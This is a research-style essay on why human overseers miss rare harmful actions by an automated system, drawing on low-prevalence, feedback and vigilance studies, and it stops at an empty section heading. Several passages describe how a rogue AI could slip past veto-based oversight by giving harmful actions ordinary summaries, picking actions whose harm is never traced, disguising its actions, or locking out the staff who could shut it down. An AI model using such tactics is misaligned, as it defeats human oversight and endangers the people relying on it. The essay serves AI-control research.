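In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting searchers correct their answers removed most of the increase in misses at low prevalence. They concluded that it removed the whole effect, which is a stronger claim than their data support. When prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, misses before correction rose by 19 percentage points, from 8% to 27%. Corrections removed 13 of those points, but misses after correction still rose from 4% to 10%. That rise was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, this is poor evidence that rarity had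 no effect.

A correction also doesn't prove that the person had recognized the tool before pressing "absent". Fleck and Mitroff acknowledge that people might have recognized it afterwards, from a lingering impression of the picture. In the two-threshold model, some corrected misses could be searches that ended slightly too soon.

### How far hasty answers explain the effect

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a harder task, searching simulated X-rays of luggage. They too let people correct their answers, but the effect remained. The results may differ because a hammer among toys and birds is obvious once someone has seen it, whereas someone may look at a weapon in a cluttered bag without ever recognizing it, and so have no reason to correct their answer.

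Other evidence counts against hasty answers as the main cause. Godwin and colleagues report that the effect persists when experimenters control for the habit of pressing one key. It persisted in their own alternating searches, for example, where half of the searches contained a target and no long run of "absent" answers could build up (though people may have fallen into a rhythm of alternating answers). In the 2024 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people had one second to reverse an answer, and the researchers excluded the reversed trials from the analysis. People still missed 22% of Ts that stood apart from other letters and 31% of Ts in crowded clusters, even though half of the displays contained a T.

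Those misses were mostly random. Wolfe and colleagues showed each display twice. If misses were entirely random, a person who misses 22% of targets should miss the same one both times in about 5% of cases (0.22 × 0.22). If they depended entirely on the display, the figure should be 22%. The results lay about 20% of the way from the first prediction to the second for isolated Ts, and 30% of the way for crowded ones. People could often find a T they had missed when they saw the display again, but letting them change their answer without another look was not enough.

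Slowing people down has had mixed results. In the 2007 baggage experiments, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly, but the miss rate stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that monitoring one's own speed is a second task, that people might have waited before starting to search, and that the extra time may have been too short to overcome the habit. Caruso and colleagues mention other work in which a forced delay reduced the criterion shift.

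Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty answers cause many misses in radiology. Their volunteers took less than three seconds per picture on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They saw this as a reason to expect no low-prevalence effect among radiologists, and cited the 2003 reading study by Gur and colleagues. But in the later mammography study, radiologists missed far more of the same cancers in the clinic than in the session where cancers were common. Hasty key presses may account for most of the effect in quick searches for obvious objects, but they are unlikely to explain that difference.

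### The criterion in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment

Fleck and Mitroff also reported false alarms, so their results allow a calculation of sensitivity and criterion. People without the option to correct had a false-alarm rate of 0.70% at 50% prevalence and 0.06% at 2%. Their hit rates were 90% and 69%. At 50% prevalence:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.0070) = 1.28 + 2.46 ≈ 3.7

c = −½[z(0.90) + z(0.0070)] = −½(1.28 − 2.46) ≈ 0.59

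At 2% prevalence:

d′ = z(0.69) − z(0.0006) = 0.50 + 3.24 ≈ 3.7

c = −½[z(0.69) + z(0.0006)] = −½(0.50 − 3.24) ≈ 1.37

Sensitivity is the same in both cases, but the criterion rises by 0.78, close to the 0.74 estimated earlier for the 2007 baggage experiment.

People must also have become stricter about what they accepted as a tool, because neither early quitting nor hasty answers alone can explain why false alarms fell by more than 90%. If people had avoided that many false alarms only by inspecting fewer items, they would have skipped more than nine-tenths of each picture and missed most of the tools. A habit of pressing "absent" should have reduced hits by about the same proportion as false alarms, but hits fell by only about a quarter.

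The group that could correct its answers also became stricter. Its false-alarm rate fell from 0.80% to 0.03%, and its criterion, calculated from the hit rates after correction, rose from about 0.33 to 1.08, nearly as large a shift as in the other group. People corrected many of their misses, but they were still more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare.

The direction of the shift is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because these calculations use group averages and very few false alarms. A criterion calculated from averages can differ from the average of individual criteria. In the group without corrections, the rates correspond to about seven false alarms in 1,000 target-free searches at 50% prevalence and six in 9,800 at 2%. In the other group, the rate at 2% is based on about three false alarms.

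### What each cause would mean for an overseer

An overseer with a low quitting threshold would glance at the summary of an action and move on without opening the details. A longer veto window would not help unless the overseer used the time. The experiment with inserted targets suggests that overseers could learn to look only briefly if most harmful actions are plain mistakes that show in the first line, such as isolating the wrong server. A rogue AI could give its action an ordinary summary, so that only the details would reveal the harm.

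An overseer with a stricter criterion for vetoing actions would read the details of a harmful one, find them slightly odd and let it through. Extra time helps only if it brings better evidence. A stricter criterion is most dangerous when the signs of harm are ambiguous, because clear evidence can meet even a strict threshold.

Under a veto, an overseer approves an action without pressing a key, but can still move on from it too quickly and realize the mistake while reading the next one. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers had their second thoughts within a few seconds, during the following search. With a one-minute window and a new action every 8.6 seconds, an overseer who reacted as quickly would still have time to cancel the earlier action, provided it was still accessible on the screen. Fleck and Mitroff similarly thought that airport screeners should be able to rewind the conveyor belt.

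After the window closes, a change of mind helps only if someone can undo the action. If the action locked out the people who could shut down a rogue AI, the overseer might recognize the mistake seconds later and find that nobody has the access needed to reverse it.

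## Feedback, and when rarity widens what counts as a threat

In some experiments, people become more willing to report a target as targets get rarer. As clear examples disappear, they start to count borderline cases that they used to let pass. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. It is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect because the criterion falls instead of rising, so people make more false alarms.

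An overseer who behaved this way would veto more questionable actions as harmful ones became scarce. That would hinder the automated defense but help catch a disguised attack. Whether rarity leads people to miss threats or to widen what they count as a threat depends largely on whether they find out if their answers were right.

### Purple dots and ethics proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue, without feedback. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, students who saw fewer blue dots called some dots blue that they had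 earlier said were not. The other group's judgments did not change.

The effect appeared even when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become less common, and even when the drop was sudden. It also appeared when the experimenters told students to judge consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

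In the last study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching. This task is one of the closest in this literature to an overseer's, because the students read a description of a proposed action and decided whether to allow it.

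Concept change may be weaker in other kinds of judgment. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports the same pattern in judgments of what counts as mental illness, but the effects were small. Levari and colleagues also began their studies with many clear targets and then made them scarce. An overseer who never saw many harmful actions on the job would not experience that decline, except perhaps when moving from a training course to the real work.

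### Why feedback reverses the effect

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people try to keep their behavior steady by monitoring either their answers or their errors. An invented example shows why the two have opposite effects. Suppose someone catches 80% of targets and raises a false alarm on 20% of other items.

| Per 100 items | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
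|---|---|---|
| "Target" answers | 50 | 26 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 | 18 |

When targets become rarer, people without feedback can notice only that they answer "target" about half as often. If they don't realize why, they may conclude that their criterion has become too strict and loosen it. With feedback, they learn that nine out of ten of their errors are false alarms, and they tighten their criterion.

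To test this, Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task online with and without a feedback message after each answer. Prevalence dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. With feedback, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue after the drop, and sometimes rejected even the bluest ones. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so feedback mainly moved the cut-off. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, which covers two experiments with 518 people, also reports that feedback reduced bias without improving sensitivity.

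A second experiment replaced the colors with rounded and bumpy shapes. Feedback again produced the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, people showed concept change only if they had not already done the task with feedback. Those who had done the feedback version first kept the strict criterion they had learned.

Control experiments compared choosing between two keys for every item with pressing a key for only one of the two answers. Changing how people answered did not reverse the effect. This matters for a veto because an overseer acts only to stop something.

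### Faces, road hazards and blood cells

In more realistic tasks, taking feedback away usually weakens or removes the low-prevalence effect, but the opposite effect seldom appears reliably.

One such task is checking whether a face matches the photo on an ID card, where the rare target is a mismatch. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found that people missed more mismatches at low prevalence only if they received feedback. *You shall not pass* (2020), which covers three experiments on fake IDs, also reports that feedback magnified the criterion shift. Results without feedback are less consistent. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, review three such face-matching studies. One found a looser criterion, Papesh and colleagues found a small concept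 change, and the third found no significant shift.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in another. Each kind of feedback had its own group of 16 drivers.

| Feedback | Missed at 50% | Missed at 4% | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% |
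|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None after individual answers | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback on individual answers, the differences in misses and criterion were small enough to be due to chance. But Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalyzed the same data and found that a smaller effect remained. They used other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked, from 0 to 1, to calculate how dangerous a clip had to look before people called it a hazard half the time. At low prevalence, this threshold rose by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 without any. Both increases were statistically significant. The experimenters had told everyone that hazards would be rare in the 4% session, which may explain the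 increase without feedback.

Medical images show a similar pattern. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgments from 803 users of a phone app who tried to tell skin cancers from harmless moles. With feedback, users applied a stricter criterion for calling an image cancer when 20% of the images showed cancer than when 50% did. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.31 at 20% and 0.34 at 50%, a slight difference in the opposite direction that could be chance.

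In the 2025 study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukemia. When prevalence fell from 50% to 20% and participants received feedback, both groups became stricter about what they called a blast cell, though the professionals less so. Neither group changed significantly without feedback.

The blast-cell study also shows that a strict criterion can persist after targets become common again. Some novices first did the task with feedback, ending at 20% prevalence, and then started again at 50% without feedback. Their criterion averaged 0.83 over the first 60 cells and 0.91 over the last 60, so they did not loosen it. An overseer who learned a strict criterion during quiet months might likewise keep it if a rogue AI suddenly caused many harmful actions, when it would be least suitable.

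### People who already know that targets are rare

Removing feedback does not protect people who know from another source that targets are rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite an earlier blast-cell experiment in which the experimenters gave no feedback but told people the prevalence before each set of images. Both novices and experts became stricter at low prevalence. The same explanation fits the radiologists who missed 30% of planted cancers in the clinic, since they knew from experience that few screening patients have cancer. It also fits Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, who never heard whether they were right but knew when tools would be rare.

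The type of target probably matters too, since concept change has been clearest where the boundary is a matter of judgment. People may doubt their own idea of "blue" or "unethical", but few would start to doubt what a hammer looks like. An overseer's standard has more room to drift when the harm depends on context, as with revoking an administrator's credentials after an unusual login, than when there is little doubt about it, as with shutting down a hospital's patient records for no reason.

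### Evidence from visual search

In most experiments on feedback, people judge one item at a time. Caruso and colleagues tested whether feedback also matters in visual search in their 2026 meta-analysis. Using 56 comparisons from 28 publications, they found a larger criterion shift in experiments with feedback after every trial than in those without feedback. The difference was −0.97 on the Hedges' *g* scale (95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08, p = .034).

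This is a large difference, but the interval is wide and only just excludes zero. It also comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Shrinking the pooled shift of −1.80 by the full 0.97 leaves about −0.83, so searchers without feedback probably still become stricter on average, but by less. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right.

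The difference was not reliable for feedback that came only as a summary after a block of trials (b = 0.14, p = .454). This is weak evidence, because all six estimates came from one publication.

In a conference presentation, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compared visual search with and without feedback. People looked for a T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. The 106 people who got feedback missed more Ts in the 20% blocks and gave up sooner when there was no T. Among the 98 people without feedback, neither misses nor search times changed reliably, but false alarms increased in the 20% blocks.

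Cox interprets the extra false alarms as concept change. If people had only loosened their criterion, they should also have missed fewer Ts, but the experiment detected no such improvement. Either the improvement was too small to detect, or people became somewhat worse at telling a T from an L. A prevalence of 20% is also far from rare, so the experiment is better evidence that feedback matters than that searchers without it would catch a target that appears once in a thousand searches.

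### What an overseer finds out

The feedback an overseer receives is likely to be one-sided. A veto leaves a record and may annoy whoever needed the blocked action, so the organization has a reason to check whether it was justified. A harmful action that goes ahead gets reported only if someone notices the damage and traces it back to that action. Wolfe describes a similar imbalance in airport security. Screeners may get feedback on a bag they stop, because someone opens it on the spot, but they probably get none on a weapon they let through.

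None of these experiments gave feedback on "target" answers alone, but the explanation by Lyu and colleagues suggests that such feedback would make people give fewer of them. The overseer in the earlier worked case vetoes eight harmful actions and 999 correct ones a day, and misses two harmful ones. If every veto were reviewed, the overseer would learn of the 999 wrong vetoes but not of the two misses, which would push the overseer toward fewer vetoes.

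Caruso and colleagues suspect that people become strict partly because feedback keeps confirming their "no target" answers. A review of vetoes contains no such confirmations, so if they are right, it might push people toward strictness less than full feedback does. Reviews may also arrive hours or days later, and Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback still needed testing.

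An organization could instead give the overseer no feedback. The results without feedback suggest that the overseer's criterion would stay fairly stable, or perhaps loosen, if the overseer does not already expect harmful actions to be rare. To give a rough idea of the trade-off, this table applies the road-hazard rates from the 4% session to the running example, with its ten harmful and 9,990 correct actions a day.

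| Feedback | Harmful actions missed | Correct actions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 4.0 | about 140 |
| Only after a miss | 2.6 | about 390 |
| None after individual answers | 2.7 | about 590 |

The last two figures for false vetoes are estimates from average sensitivity and criterion, and all the figures assume that a prevalence of 0.1% would produce the same rates as 4%. Even so, they suggest that an overseer who gets no feedback would catch one or two more harmful actions each day and issue several hundred more false vetoes. Few organizations would accept that many false vetoes without complaint, and those complaints are feedback. An overseer who starts with no feedback may therefore soon get one-sided feedback.

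The overseer would still find out about some misses. If the software isolates a healthy server, its users will probably call within minutes, and the overseer can learn to look out for that mistake. A rogue AI trying to avoid attention could choose actions whose harm shows up late or is never traced. The overseer would then become better calibrated for ordinary mistakes but learn nothing from the rogue AI's successes.

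## When missing rare targets is the rational choice

An overseer who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would let most of the harmful actions through, even with perfect concentration. When 999 actions in 1,000 are correct, a suspicious-looking action is usually fine, so stopping it is usually a mistake.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. Cycling on a rainy day is a miss, and driving on a dry day is a false alarm. How dark the clouds should be before the person drives depends on how often it rains and how much worse it is to get soaked than to drive needlessly. The overseer's best cut-off likewise depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad each error is.

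### Deriving the best cut-off

Let *p* be the prevalence of harmful actions, *M* the cost of a miss and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions cost nothing. The overseer's impression of an action is a point *x* on the scale of suspicion. The likelihood ratio L(*x*) is the height of the harmful curve at that point divided by the height of the correct curve, or how many times more typical the impression is of harmful actions than of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is harmful are

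odds = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × L(*x*)

Silence costs *M* if the action is harmful, and a veto costs *A* if it is correct. On average the veto is cheaper when the odds multiplied by *M* exceed *A*. Rearranging this gives the rule: veto when L(*x*) is greater than β, where

β = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*A*/*M*)

For two bell curves of equal width, centered at 0 and d′, the likelihood ratio is exp(d′*x* − d′²/2). Setting it equal to β and solving for *x* gives the best cut-off, measured from the center of the correct curve:

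*k* = ln β/d′ + d′/2

The midpoint between the curves is at d′/2, so the best criterion (c) is ln β/d′.

Suppose the overseer has a d′ of 2.5, somewhat better than in the earlier worked case, and both errors cost the same.

| Prevalence | β | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 89% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.88 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.84 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2.76 | 6.5% | 0.003% |

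The overseer is equally good at telling harmful actions from correct ones in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an overseer following the best policy stops about two harmful actions every three days and makes about one false veto in the same period. Missed harmful actions and false vetoes together come to 9.6 errors a day, compared with ten for an overseer who never vetoes anything. If all errors count the same, even a skilled and perfectly rational overseer is hardly worth employing at this prevalence.

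### The price of catching nine in ten

Some errors are worse than others. A false veto might leave a suspect server connected for a few extra minutes, while a miss might lock out the staff who could shut down a rogue AI. The next table shows how the best policy for the running example changes with the relative harm of the two errors, again with a d′ of 2.5.

| Cost of a miss, in false vetoes | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | Correct actions stopped, of 9,990 | Share of vetoes that are right |
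|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 69% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 150 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 1,055 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 3,700 | 0.3% |

If a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false veto, this offsets the rarity of harmful actions. The cut-off returns to where it was at 50% prevalence, and the overseer catches about nine in ten harmful actions. The overseer should then veto any action with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. That is the average chance across all actions, so the overseer should stop any action that looks even slightly more likely than average to be harmful.

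The overseers would then issue about 1,064 vetoes a day, one every 81 seconds, and fewer than one in 100 would be right. Spending five minutes checking each veto would take 89 hours a day, or eleven people on eight-hour shifts. Vetoing this often is still worthwhile on the assumed costs. If a false veto costs one unit, errors cost about 2,100 units a day in total, compared with 10,000 if nobody vetoes anything.

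The best policy would not feel worthwhile to the people involved. An overseer team that follows it makes 1,056 mistakes a day, compared with ten for a team that never vetoes, so any appraisal that counts mistakes favors never vetoing. The overseers also see about 118 false vetoes for every harmful action they stop, so they could easily conclude that they are too suspicious.

An experiment on recognition memory suggests how strong this pull can be. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, had students study computer-generated pictures of "suspicious" people and then pick them out on a simulated security patrol. In some blocks, the instructions stressed that it was very important not to miss anyone suspicious and that wrongly stopping an innocent person was only a minor inconvenience. Thirty percent of the people on the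 patrol were suspicious. Without feedback, the students missed 31% of them. With feedback, including a reprimand in red after each miss, the miss rate was about ten percentage points higher.

Kantner and colleagues think the students learned from the feedback that most people were innocent and then tried to be right as often as possible, despite their instructions. When the experimenters made half of the people suspicious, feedback reduced misses instead. An overseer whose vetoes are wrong 99% of the time would get a much stronger lesson of the same kind.

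Some shift toward approving may also be justified. The calculation assumes that the thousandth false veto of the day does no more harm than the first. But an organization that blocks a tenth of its own defensive actions may be making it easier for real attackers to succeed. If so, each additional false veto does more harm than the last, and the best cut-off is higher than the one above.

### People shift less than the ideal

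If the low-prevalence effect came simply from people trying to minimize errors, their criteria would move further than they do. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool-search experiment, sensitivity was about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence. This drop in prevalence multiplies the error-minimizing β by 49, so the criterion should have risen by ln 49/3.7, or 1.05. It rose by 0.78, about three-quarters of that.

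The radiologists in the mammography study fell much further short. In the session where half the cases were cancers, their d′ and c imply that they treated a miss as about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With that same ratio in the clinic, where about 1% of cases were cancers, their best criterion would have been about 3.0 and they would have caught roughly 1% of the cancers. Their actual criterion was 0.16, and they caught 70%. Either they thought a miss was far worse when the patients were real (about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, by the same calculation) or they adjusted only slightly to the rarity of cancer. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but it doesn't support the idea that radiologists overreact to low prevalence.

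People seem to adjust more readily to how common something is than to how much it matters. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*. Their online volunteers saw two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and chose the one with more dots. Sometimes they were told that one side was three times as likely to be correct. At other times, they were told that a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. Both change β by a factor of three, so the ideal shift is the same.

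The typical volunteer's criterion moved 70–80% of the way to the ideal for probabilities but only about a third of the way for rewards. The favored side was correct on only 66% of trials, not 75%, so by the real frequencies people adjusted slightly too much to probability, which makes the contrast with rewards even larger.

This imbalance is bad for a veto. The logarithm of β is a sum of one term for prevalence and one for costs:

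ln β = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] + ln(*A*/*M*)

In the running example, where a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false veto, the prevalence term is about +6.9 and the cost term about −6.9. An overseer who gave both half their proper weight would still choose the right cut-off. One who gave prevalence three-quarters of its weight and costs a third would have terms of +5.2 and −2.3, which would put the cut-off at 1.15 instead of 0. That overseer would catch 5.4 of the ten harmful actions and issue about 80 false vetoes. These exact figures mean little, because going from ratios of three to ratios of 1,000 is a large extrapolation. But whenever a miss is costly enough to cancel out the rarity of harmful actions, as it is here, people who underrate costs more than rarity will be too reluctant to veto. If a miss were only ten times as costly as a false veto, the same weights would leave the overseer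 close to the best cut-off.

Weak evidence makes the problem worse. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) reports that people's criteria were further from the ideal when images had lower contrast, perhaps because the ideal becomes extreme. Suppose a rogue AI disguised its actions so well that d′ fell to 0.5. The best policy would be to veto almost nothing if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false veto, and almost everything if it were 10,000 times as bad. In both cases, how suspicious an individual action looked would make almost no difference to the decision.

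### Paying people to find rare targets

An organization could try to correct the imbalance by rewarding hits and penalizing misses. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Homo economicus in visual search* (Koch and Perona, 2009), which varied both how often targets appeared and the payments for finding or missing them. Detection fell when targets were rarer, but larger rewards brought it back up. A model in which people maximize their expected reward accurately predicted detection in every condition.

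Earlier studies had found people less responsive to rewards. Koch and Perona argue that those studies assumed people value points in proportion to their number. The objection is reasonable, but it also weakens the claim that people behave optimally, because someone can maximize reward as they perceive it and still respond too little to the consequences the organization cares about.

Rewards had less effect when people searched for several targets at once. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, gave each volunteer three household objects to look for, such as a kettle or a helmet. Half the displays contained one of the three. Of these, 70% contained the common target, 20% the medium one and 10% the rare one. In one experiment the common target earned one point and the rare one seven, so frequency multiplied by reward was the same for both. If volunteers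 had followed that product, they should have missed both equally often.

They still missed the rare target more often, with odds of a miss about 3.8 times those for the common target. In a separate experiment where every target earned two points, the ratio was about 7.4. The larger reward therefore weakened the effect without removing it, though the comparison was exploratory and used different people in each experiment, and the points only bought tickets for a £25 lottery. Hadjipanayi and colleagues list other studies with conflicting results on whether reward can overcome the effect of rarity. They suggest trying penalties for misses, which had worked well in simpler tasks.

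Kantner and colleagues tested penalties in a memory task so hard that students could barely tell the people they had studied from new ones (d′ was about 0.15). Each correct answer earned ten cents. In some blocks a miss cost 20 cents and a false alarm cost nothing, and in others the penalties were reversed. Students had studied half of the people pictured, so the most profitable strategy was to always give the answer that carried no penalty. Yet they made the expensive error about 30% of the time without feedback and 20% with it. The penalties worked no better than telling people which answer was more likely, which was tried in another version of the task.

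Green and Swets, who wrote a classic text on signal detection, had noticed the same reluctance to adopt extreme criteria. They suspected that people find it irresponsible to give answers they could have given without looking or listening. Overseers might feel the same about vetoing everything of a certain kind without reading it, even when that is the best policy.

Criticism can also move the cut-off. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked untrained volunteers to search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, they falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%. That group missed fewer cancers than volunteers who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without was not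 reliably different. In a second experiment, the researchers falsely criticized volunteers for both misses and false alarms. False alarms rose again, but misses did not reliably fall.

Appealing to the stakes worked better. Volunteers who read that research like this might help save lives missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral passage, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But each group had only 20 people, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed. The volunteers who read about saving lives also had a lower criterion, which normally means more false alarms.

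### Bias or sensible response

Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most circumstances. For example, someone who thinks they have just seen a flying saucer should usually conclude that they haven't. But Evans and colleagues add that the effect may not be adaptive in medical screening.

Other findings make the effect seem sensible. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search*, Schwark, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) let people report a target by clicking on it or, if they had not seen it, by pressing a "target present" button. People used the button more when searches were difficult and when targets were common. They responded similarly even in an experiment with no targets. Guessing from prevalence is reasonable when the image doesn't show clearly whether a target is present, but when errors are rare, an overseer who guesses this way will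 guess that the automated system's action is correct.

Quitting early can be reasonable for the same reason. Suppose one more second of reading has a 5% chance of revealing the harm in a harmful action. That second prevents a miss one time in 40 when half of actions are harmful, but one time in 20,000 when 0.1% are. An overseer who receives a new action every 8.6 seconds could spend that second on the next one instead.

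But this defense doesn't cover the whole effect. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers corrected many of their misses within seconds, so those answers were mistakes by the volunteers' own standards. People can also keep a cut-off that suited an earlier situation. In Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, students screened X-rays of luggage for four seconds each, clicking on a weapon if they saw one and otherwise letting the time run out, much as an overseer does. They trained with weapons in 100%, 50% or 20% of the bags. All three groups then searched for unfamiliar weapons at 20% prevalence, without being told the rate. The groups' false-alarm rates were 42%, 19% and 2% respectively. If people were calculating the best response to current conditions, the groups should have converged, although they had only 100 bags in which to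 do so.

The low-prevalence effect is therefore partly due to haste and habit, but most of the criterion shift looks like a reasonable response to rarity by people who give too little weight to the harm of a miss. Calling the shift a bias is misleading because it suggests that a more rational overseer would do much better. An overseer who minimized errors would do worse than the volunteers and radiologists in these studies, and one who correctly weighed the harms of misses and false vetoes would still have to issue about 1,055 false vetoes to catch nine harmful actions.

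Incentives can only move the overseer from one row of the cost table to another. To catch nine in ten unsafe actions with ten false vetoes a day instead of 1,055, the overseer would need a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.4. If sensitivity grows with the square root of the evidence's precision, as in the earlier model of checking, the evidence would have to be about three times as precise. The alternative is to raise prevalence by screening out safe actions before the overseer sees them.

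## Lapses of attention and trust in reliable automation

An overseer with the right cut-off still has to be paying attention when a harmful action arrives. Apart from rarity, two things can prevent this. The first is the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as the overseer's watch goes on. The second is automation complacency, which is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Complacency depends on how reliable the software has been and on what other work the overseer has.

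The distinction has practical consequences. A break can restore a tired overseer's attention, for example, but it doesn't make harmful actions any more common.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

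In a study published in 1948, Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report when the pointer made a double step instead of a single one. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. An overseer on an eight-hour shift without effective breaks would spend more than seven hours at the lower level.

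The size of the drop varies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces early results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two. The paper also reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

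### What declines during a watch

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. In 1979 Parasuraman concluded that criteria became stricter in all kinds of task, but that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread than Parasuraman had concluded.

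In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses were an artifact of very low false-alarm rates. Suppose a watcher sees 200 harmless cases in each half of a session and raises no false alarms, while the hit rate falls from 77% in the first half to 60% in the second. The usual correction counts zero false alarms as half of one, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25% in both halves, and the calculated d′ falls from about 3.5 to 3.1. But a constant d′ of 3.5 with a criterion that rises from 1.0 to 1.5 would produce the same hit rates and, on average, less than one false alarm in each half. The criterion shift looks like a loss of sensitivity because the false-alarm count is already zero in the first half and can't fall further.

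To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added the names of other animals as lures, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only responses to targets and lures, the criterion still rose but sensitivity no longer fell. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring either change. They also said that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

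Hits and false alarms alone cannot settle the dispute, because watchers also sometimes stop paying attention. These lapses are distinct from a strict criterion or poor sensitivity, and they make people miss obvious targets as well as subtle ones. To separate the three causes, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported a target at each strength. A stricter criterion moves this curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses of attention lower its top. The curves from their 99 volunteers showed all three changes.

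Later work has cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* applied the same method to 356 people, using a fast task with noisy images that should have encouraged such a loss. People's criteria became stricter and their lapses more frequent, but the data were decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* also attributes the decline in detection to stricter criteria, lapses and a change in how people guess when they aren't paying attention.

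These results are a problem for the popular theory that watching drains a limited supply of mental resources. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) also criticizes that theory as vague. The results suggest that an overseer late in a shift could still recognize a harmful action, but would be more reluctant to veto it or might not be looking. A loss of sensitivity is even less likely in the running example because the overseer gets an event only every 8.6 seconds, while Parasuraman's fast tasks had one at least every 2.5 seconds.

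### A model of lapses

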